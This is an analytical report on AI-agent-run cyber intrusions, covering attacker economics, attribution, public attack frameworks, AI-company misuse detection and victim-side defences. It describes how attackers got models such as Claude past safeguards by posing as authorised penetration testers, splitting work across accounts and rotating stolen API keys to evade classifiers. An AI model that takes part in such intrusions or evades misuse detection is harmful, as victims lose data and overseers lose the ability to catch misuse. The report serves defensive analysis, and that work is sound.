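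To save attention, the operator had told the agents not to interrupt. The agents therefore decided on their own that some promising targets, including a military base in Honduras, were out of scope, and passed over them. A short question to the operator might have led to a different decision. When *m* is reduced to almost nothing, the agents also make the decisions that the operator would have wanted to make.

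Computing costs set another limit, and Acronis reports that the local models were short of resources. Paying for a better model might not have been cheap either. The median cost of a successful GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range was $168, so 300 attempts at that price would come to about $50,000. Most real attempts end early and would cost far less, and attackers who steal access to AI services don't pay for it. For a thief selling large amounts of data, the cost of computing is probably a smaller obstacle than finding a model that will do the work.

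Preparation also takes time, but the operator can spread it over many targets. If the system took 200 hours to build, that would be 40 minutes for each of 300 targets, or nearly seven hours for each of 30. Nobody has published the real figure. Radar Digital reports that only nine of the 12 agents were active, so some of the preparation may have been wasted.

The number of people involved is less certain than Acronis' account suggests. Acronis is highly confident that one person in the city of Hualien ran the agents. On 16 November, Taiwan's Investigation Bureau announced that it was investigating three suspects, two of them in detention, over the sale of ambulance data to funeral companies. The companies allegedly used the data to contact families shortly after a death. Acronis could be right if one suspect ran the agents and others found buyers, but that person would then have handled only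 part of the campaign. The suspects have not been convicted, and the authorities have not said what each of them did.

The case supports a limited version of the argument. Agents let one person try to enter far more organisations, but a scanner can also try hundreds. The better evidence of a gain is that one person using unreliable models apparently got data or access at about ten organisations in three countries. The size of that gain is uncertain because nobody knows how many organisations the same person could have entered with ordinary tools.

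### What skill reveals about an attacker

Analysts have often taken custom tools and long campaigns against many victims as signs of a state-backed group, because few others had the people and money for them. Anthropic argues that AI has removed this gap between state-backed groups and other attackers, and that sophistication has "stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Townsend (2026) reports a similar warning from Google in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

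Sophisticated work is weaker evidence of a state's involvement if AI has made such work less distinctive of states. Suppose that, before looking closely at the break-in at Marlow, an analyst thinks states are behind one in ten intrusions like it. She then finds that the intruder's work was sophisticated. If such work is 20 times as likely from a state as from anyone else, the odds that a state was responsible rise from 1:9 to 20:9, a probability of 69 per cent. If AI has reduced that ratio from 20 to 2, the same finding raises the probability from 10 to only 18 per cent.

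One example is GTG-50014, Anthropic's label for suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment not to release it. The affiliates seem to have worked separately, each with their own tools. They took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press the company to pay. At an airline, they reached systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. In another intrusion, they went from one developer's stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

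The affiliates often relied on Claude to make sense of the victims' systems, so an analyst who saw only the speed of these intrusions might have overestimated the group's expertise.

The hacktivist GTG-50029, a French speaker, is a more striking example. In the spring of 2026 the attacker targeted European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and their software suppliers. The attacker stole about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns, including some that showed people's political opinions. The attacker also stole party donor and member records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and student applications, some from minors. On one victim's website, the attacker hid a backdoor and tampered with the backups, presumably so that restoring them would let the attacker back in.

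The hacktivist then combined the stolen data with material from older breaches, including national health identifiers, in a dark web search engine with tens of millions of rows. Visitors could look up people connected with the targeted political movement by name. According to Anthropic, one person built the whole platform. A campaign with this many stages, from the first break-in to a finished product, would once have suggested an organised team.

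The case doesn't show that an unskilled person could have done it. Anthropic presents it as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious threats, but doesn't report what this person could do without Claude. Someone able to plan the search engine and keep a month-long campaign going may already have been a good programmer. The same doubt applies to GTG-10007. Two of its operators were undergraduates, but they studied computing, and one had interned at a security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another.

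These cases are therefore better evidence that AI can replace a team than that it can replace expertise. That is enough to weaken the old inference, because analysts partly used the amount of work done to estimate how many people and how much money an attacker had.

### Public frameworks in attacks

The spread of public agent frameworks weakens the inference further, because different kinds of attackers can now download much the same scaffolding. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) describes attackers using ARTEX and similar frameworks to automate much of their recent intrusions. Microsoft has linked another framework, CyberStrikeAI, to an attack on an internet provider, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). The table lists some of the published cases.

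| Framework | Where it appeared | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| PentAGI | Scans of many organisations in Asia, using a customised version, from late August to early October 2026 | Riley |
| CAIRN | An intrusion in the US aerospace sector | Riley |
| ARTEX | Attacks on organisations in South Korea and Japan | The Hacker News |
| CyberStrikeAI | Tests of at least 19 organisations, 16 or more of them in Japan | The Hacker News |
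| CyberStrikeAI | An internet provider, where the attacker reached subscriber records and planted backdoors on three servers within 13 minutes | The Hacker News |

Not all of these were successful break-ins. In the Japanese case, the framework divided the work among 44 agents and wrote a report on each organisation in the same format, but The Hacker News describes the activity only as validation. The list also can't show how many attackers use each framework, because one group could account for several sightings.

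Anthropic reports that GTG-50020, a criminal group, and GTG-50029 both used public frameworks such as PentAGI. State-linked groups may be doing the same. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* describes an attack in which the hackers built their system entirely from open-source parts. So an analyst can't assume that a public framework found on a server belongs to an amateur, or that impressive results came from a state.

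But analysts never relied on skill alone to identify attackers, and other clues still work. Anthropic linked GTG-20006 to Russian state espionage partly through the targets it chose and how it worked. Acronis placed the operator it studied in a particular city, and the criminals in several of these cases exposed their own servers. AI can help a lone attacker do more without making that person careful.

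Anthropic suggests that intent now separates states from other attackers better than sophistication does. This fits the published campaigns, in which people mostly still chose the victims and decided how to use what they stole. But intent may become clear only after the theft. Even with access to the attacker's whole server, Acronis could not identify a specific aim beyond compromising as many organisations as possible, presumably for money. Taiwanese investigators gave a more specific explanation, alleging that funeral companies were buying the data.

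### Notable cases and typical ones

The claim that AI-run intrusion is becoming common rests on three observations: companies have published many more cases since GTG-1002, the attackers range from state-linked groups to lone individuals, and anyone can download a framework. In Anthropic's September 2026 account, AI executed or orchestrated most of the cyber operations described. Google Threat Intelligence Group also reported in November that attackers are increasingly moving from simple prompts to autonomous frameworks.

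However, Anthropic selected its cases because they were notable, so a high proportion of AI-run operations among them doesn't show that the proportion is high among all intrusions. It doesn't show this even for attackers who use Claude, since only 6.5 per cent of the 832 banned accounts had used Claude for lateral movement.

The low figure, 6.5 per cent, is no better as an estimate for attackers in general. It leaves out later stages that bans cut short or that Anthropic could not see, as well as many of the cases in the September account, which came after the study ended in March 2026. It is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often attackers now use AI inside networks.

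Some claims don't distinguish between using AI at all and letting it run an intrusion. ITPro reports that Google researchers assume all threat actors use AI "in some capacity". That may well be true, but it includes a criminal who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in a phishing email, so it doesn't show how many threat actors let agents choose the next step in an intrusion.

TrendAI's three cases differ in how much of the work AI did. In one, CyberStrikeAI's agents ran the process from reconnaissance to reporting. In another, a person led a 24-day campaign and used a language model to plan and write tools faster. In the third, the attacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and ran at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. TrendAI published all three because AI played an important part, but agents ran only one of them. The third case also shows that an experienced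 operator can keep up a steady pace without handing the intrusion to agents.

Claims to be first are no better as a measure of frequency. Sysdig described JadePuffer as the first ransomware operation run entirely by a language model. TechRadar called the attack on Taiwan a world first in August, and Google announced the first fully automated discovery and exploitation of flaws in November. All three claims could be right under their own definitions, but together they can't show a trend because each describes a different kind of event.

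The evidence supports some growth in AI-run intrusions. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Unit 42, TrendAI and Acronis have described intrusions in which agents carried out several stages, and their evidence comes from different sources. More researchers are also looking for such cases, which would increase the number published even if attackers had changed nothing. That probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because models have improved and ready-made frameworks have become easier to get. But the published cases give only a minimum number of AI-run intrusions, and nobody can calculate their share of all intrusions without knowing how many other intrusions took place.

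Incident responders could estimate the share by examining a random sample of intrusions, whether or not anyone suspected AI. If they checked 200 and found that agents had carried out the later stages in 20, the estimate would be 10 per cent, with a sampling error of about 4 points either way. Unclear cases could add much more uncertainty. If responders couldn't tell from the records whether a person or an agent had carried out those stages in another 60 of the 200, the share within the sample could be anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent.

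## Where a staged campaign can be detected and stopped

The AI company, the cloud provider and the victim each see a different part of an AI-run break-in, and each can interrupt only some of its stages.

### Who can act at each stage

The table below is an inference from the published cases. It assumes that the attackers use a model running on an AI company's servers. If they don't, none of the table's entries for the AI company apply.

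| Stage | Who can see it | What can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Building the framework | The AI company, if its model helps write the code; researchers who scan for exposed control panels | Account bans; removal of public code |
| Reconnaissance | The AI company; the target, as probes of its public systems | Blocked requests; taking unneeded systems offline |
| First access | The AI company; the target; sometimes a supplier | Software updates; stronger sign-in checks |
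| Credentials and lateral movement | The target; the AI company, through the results of tool calls | Security software on each machine; revoked credentials |
| Collection and exfiltration | The target and its cloud provider; the AI company, if the agent handles the data | Ending sessions and isolating accounts |
| Using the data | Police and the people whose data it is; the AI company, if a model sorts the data or drafts demands | Arrests; account bans |

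The first stage is hard to stop because lawful testers use the same frameworks as attackers. The developer of ARTEX, a public framework, took its code offline on 8 October 2026 after reports of misuse, but the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that copies, altered versions and a commercial edition remain available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) counts more than 700 PentAGI panels. An open panel is a useful lead, but some panels presumably belong to people testing their own networks.

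### Judging one request or a whole account

GTG-1002's framework gave each Claude session a task that a hired penetration tester might also have requested. A filter that checks only one such request can't block the attacker without also blocking the tester.

Weak clues can add up when defenders look at a whole session or account. Suppose one in 10,000 accounts belongs to an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to make a certain request. One such request raises the probability that an account belongs to an attacker from 0.01 to 0.02 per cent. Fifteen independent clues of the same strength would multiply the odds by 32,768 (2^15) and raise the probability to 77 per cent.

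In practice, the clues are seldom independent. A hired tester also scans a network, tries passwords and opens databases, so after the scan, the later steps are weaker evidence of an attack than the calculation implies. The difference is whether the target gave permission, and a user can lie about that in a prompt, as GTG-1002 did. An account's history offers better clues, because few testers would work on thirty unrelated organisations at once and sort the records they found by intelligence value.

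Attackers can weaken this method by splitting their work among several accounts. If Marlow's attackers use five accounts and the fifteen clues are spread equally among them, each account shows three, and the probability for each is only 0.08 per cent. The AI company then has to work out that the accounts are connected. GTG-1002 used many accounts, which may partly explain why Anthropic took up to two weeks to notice it.

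Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is developing signals for detecting orchestration. These signals can help only when combined with evidence about what the agent is working on, because ordinary coding agents also take many steps on their own, change direction and use tools through MCP.

### Blocking, bans and verified access

AI companies look for misuse with classifiers, programs that sort text or activity into categories such as "malware development". Anthropic also uses probes, which in AI research are usually small classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its words. According to Guru and colleagues, Anthropic updated its classifiers and probes after studying the 832 banned accounts.

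A classifier can alert an investigator or stop a request immediately. Anthropic's most capable models have real-time blocking for prohibited work such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. Blocking can prevent a step, whereas an investigation may end after the attacker has taken the data. But blocking works best on plainly harmful requests, and much of GTG-1002's work did not look that way.

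Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals continue using its models for defensive work that involves the same tasks attackers perform. Verification gives the company a reason to trust the person, but a verified tester could still attack an organisation that never agreed to a test.

Attackers also have reason to steal verified accounts. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted access programmes. GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to get access to an unreleased Claude model. All of them failed, which is some evidence that the restrictions held. The attempts also show that at least one criminal group was not satisfied with the models it could already use.

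Banning an account stops the agents that depend on it, but any passwords or backdoors the group already has still work. A ban therefore helps Marlow much more if the AI company also tells Marlow about the break-in. Anthropic notified victims in the GTG-1002 case. SecurityBrief reports that Google disabled accounts and other assets in several of its cases and used what it learned to improve its models' safeguards.

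It is hard to judge how well these measures work overall. Guru and colleagues don't report how often Anthropic's safeguards miss an attack or block legitimate work. The lack of known misuse of Anthropic's best-protected models is weak evidence that the safeguards work, because attackers may have avoided those models when others were good enough.

### Stolen keys, resold access and unwatched models

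An attacker using a stolen API key looks like a paying customer. Anthropic says a thief can sell the key, use computing at someone else's expense, and conceal their activity. Attackers find many of these keys in public code and mobile apps, where customers have left them by mistake.

GTG-50029, the lone hacktivist, built a tool that found exposed keys, checked that they worked and rotated among them. This mixed the attacker's requests with those of the keys' owners and scattered the clues across several accounts, each with a legitimate history. GTG-50020 automatically switched to a victim's keys once it had them, so the victim paid for further attacks, including those on itself.

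The AI company can cancel a stolen key, but that may stop the customer's own products from working, so the company has to decide whether unusual activity is theft or a new project. The customer can tell more easily because it knows what work it ordered. Unit 42 warns that thieves can run up millions of dollars in charges, which a customer should notice. A thief who uses only a little of each stolen key's allowance may go unnoticed for longer.

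Some intruders switch on AI services that the victim wasn't using. SecurityBrief describes a case from Google in which an intruder used an exposed access token to enter a victim's cloud account, enabled the account's AI services and requested more graphics hardware. Both steps go through the cloud provider, so the provider or the customer could have caught them before the bill arrived.

Resold access also hides attackers, because a reseller may send many people's requests through one account, and the AI company can't easily tell the users apart. Resellers may also steal from their customers. GTG-50021 advertised cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and installed software that stole their Anthropic credentials, which it then sold to other resellers.

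AI companies can do least about open-weight models, which anyone can download. The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on attackers' ARTEX systems, and that the DeepSeek Flash family dominated. It attributes this to their ability, low cost and lack of observable safeguards against requests framed as testing.

When attackers rent a downloadable model from DeepSeek or a cloud company, that company has records it could examine. Nobody else has records if the attackers run the model on their own machines, but they then have to pay for the hardware. The Taiwanese operator of BOSSAI also found local models weak and short of resources, though that limit is shrinking as downloadable models improve. Strict safeguards at a few companies can therefore make attacks harder for some groups without stopping those that can use another model.

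### Traces in the victim's systems

The target of an attack can look for the intruder's behavior whichever model the intruder uses. Cruz and colleagues recommend looking for bursts of requests, several sign-ins at once, and refused requests quickly followed by accepted ones. Agents produce these patterns because their sub-agents run in parallel and because an agent that gets an error message can change its request and try again within seconds.

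The structured notes that agents left in Unit 42's ten-hour case are another trace. Such notes are stronger evidence of an intrusion on Marlow's bookings database, where no coding agent should be running, than on a programmer's laptop, where a lawful one may have written them.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) adds two signs of an attack, the rapid creation of account names and the immediate use of newly found credentials. ("Super intelligence" is the FBI's term for the AI in these attacks.) Some traffic from the ARTEX framework carries the framework's name, while other attackers label their traffic with reassuring words such as "authorized". These labels are easy to change, and the FBI expects some attackers to change them after reconnaissance. It also warns that an internet address used in an old attack may now belong to someone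 harmless.

*Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) also describes campaigns in which agents used standard tools but left "distinct operational traces". In October 2026, Google published guidance for these intrusions and called them a "new paradigm". Arete, an incident response company, emphasises that attackers still look for exposed systems, guest accounts with too many permissions and weak sign-in checks. Both descriptions can be right, because fixing an old weakness becomes more urgent when an intruder can find and use it within hours.

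A victim may also have only part of the evidence. In one attack through a cloud backup service, the intruders tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' systems. A customer would have seen an attempt or two from a supplier it trusted, but the supplier could have seen the whole pattern. The FBI first reported that this attack "enabled access" to those customers. Its later guide, *Countershift 01*, mentions only attempts to sign in, so the number is not a count of break-ins.

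### Controls that held

A form of branch protection stopped the attempted backdoors in the ten-hour intrusion. A branch is a version of a project's code. Branch protection prevents anyone from changing an important branch without meeting set conditions, such as a colleague's approval, which an agent can't obtain by working faster. The protection held even though the attacker already had powerful credentials.

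The FBI describes an ARTEX case in which security software on individual machines also blocked several attempts to move to the servers that control a company's accounts. But the FBI reports that agents made an inventory of the machines without such software. Even if a company protects most of its machines, an agent may therefore still have a list of unprotected ones to move to.

Weak control over accounts is a more common problem. Unit 42's *Incident Response Report* (2026) found that it contributed materially to almost 90 per cent of the incidents the company investigated, whether or not the attackers used AI. The FBI recommends replacing permanent machine credentials with short-lived ones that allow only a particular task. If the key on Marlow's file server had expired after an hour and given access to only one table, the agent could have taken much less with it.

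The FBI also advises companies to first fix the weaknesses that lie on a path to important systems, instead of working down a list by severity. At Marlow, a forgotten key in a settings file might look minor, but it connects the clerk's account to the bookings database. Agents are good at finding such connections, so scoring each weakness separately can understate the risk of several combined.

### Cutting off every route at once

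If Marlow's security staff find the intruder, resetting the clerk's password may do little to keep her out. She may still have an open session, the technician's key and a spare account. She may also have changed the build system, which turns the company's code into working software, so that it gives her a new key whenever it runs.

In the ten-hour intrusion, agents set up access through several such routes. Cruz and colleagues therefore recommend revoking credentials, ending sessions, freezing build systems and isolating cloud accounts at the same time. If Marlow closes five routes one at a time and takes 20 minutes over each, the last closes 80 minutes after the first. An agent that can use any remaining route to make a new key in five minutes could undo the first repair long before Marlow closes the last route.

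Attackers plan for stolen credentials to be changed or expire. Anthropic reports that suspected ShinyHunters affiliates created new credentials inside victims' systems to keep their access if the old ones were changed. GTG-20006 had scheduled jobs that renewed stolen tokens, so waiting for those tokens to expire would not have ended its access.

To respond to an intrusion immediately, a company has to decide beforehand what its response will be. The FBI recommends that systems automatically revoke compromised credentials and isolate affected machines, and that people review the result afterwards. *Countershift 01* adds that a company should write down which protections run automatically, what the person on call may do without asking, and who decides if the usual approver is away. It also recommends testing whether disabling an account ends its open sessions, because blocking new sign-ins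 may leave existing sessions open.

Automatic action can also do harm, since it will sometimes cut off an innocent employee. A simple rule is to act when the probability of an intrusion is higher than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. If locking the clerk's account costs Marlow $200 and would prevent a $1 million theft, locking it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.02 per cent. Shutting down bookings for a day to prevent the same theft, at a cost of $200,000, is worthwhile only above 20 per cent. The rule fits the FBI's advice to start with narrow, reversible protections and leave the shutdown of an essential service to the person responsible for it.

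### The time that attackers' approvals give

In the GTG-1002 campaign, most of the time defenders had to respond came from Claude's working time, and the approvals added little. Even if review took the largest share of time that Anthropic's figures allow, ten minutes after an hour of Claude's work, removing it would have shortened the attack by only a seventh.

The wait for approval may have been much longer than the review itself. Anthropic reports how long the operators spent on each approval but not how long Claude's findings sat unread. The group kept office hours, so a report that Claude finished on a Friday evening might have waited until Monday.

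Even a long wait for the operator's approval helps defenders only if they already know about the attack, because an idle agent produces few new alerts. A target that noticed Claude's scans and tests could have fixed the weakness while the operator was deciding whether to exploit it. During the later approvals, a victim could have used the wait only if it had already found the intruder inside its network.

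Automated campaigns have fewer of these pauses. Cisco Talos says ARTEX needs relatively little from its operator once a task starts. SiliconANGLE reports that the agents in Google's six-hour credential theft changed internet addresses by themselves. Blocking one address would therefore not have delayed them for long.

The FBI reports that some ARTEX intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. Attackers were already getting faster before ARTEX appeared. Digitalisation World's *Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports that the time to data theft fell from five hours to about 72 minutes. According to *Countershift 01*, the 72 minutes applies to the fastest quarter of the intrusions that the firm investigated in 2025. The figure covers all kinds of attack, so it can't show how much of the change came from AI. Whatever the cause, a company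 that needs half an hour each to read an alert, get approval and act on it would take 90 minutes to respond, and the data would already be gone.

### Whether noisy agents are easier to catch

AI agents often produce more detectable activity than a careful person would. Arete has seen ARTEX create accounts rapidly and probe the same systems repeatedly, and says this offers an early chance to detect it. The FBI also says the traffic may set off alerts, but warns that the attack may finish before defenders can coordinate a response. Cisco Talos also warns that people may be unable to identify, assess and react to an attack in time.

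An agent's speed gives defenders less time to notice an intrusion, but any extra noise it makes raises the chance of detection in each hour. Suppose a person needs 80 working hours for an intrusion and has a 1 per cent chance of being noticed in each hour. An agent does the same work in eight hours, roughly the speed-up that Unit 42 estimated for its ten-hour case. The table shows the chance that the defender notices in time if the agent is five or ten times as noisy per hour. These rates are hypothetical, and the calculation treats each hour as independent.

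| | Person, 1% per hour | Agent, 5% per hour | Agent, 10% per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed before the work ends | 55% | 34% | 57% |
| Noticed with at least three hours left | 54% | 23% | 41% |

The agent must make about ten times as much noise as the person to be equally likely to get caught before it finishes. If the defender needs three hours to respond, the agent is still less likely to be caught even at that noise level. An automatic response removes most of the difference between the two rows, which is the best argument for the FBI's advice.

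A fast agent can still be hard to detect. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time* that Amazon executives have warned that attackers can blend in even when their tools leave recognisable traces. One way is to take over accounts that belong to software instead of people. Those accounts already make many requests at all hours, so a burst of requests from one looks less unusual than it would from Marlow's clerk. In the ten-hour intrusion, the attacker also used the victim's AI services, which can hide an agent's traffic among requests the company expects.

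Attackers could also tell their agents to slow down, and might lose little by it because agents can work on many targets at once. Responders' impression that agents are noisy comes from the intrusions they found, which are less likely to include quiet agents. A fair test would compare how often and how early defenders notice agents and people attacking the same monitored network.
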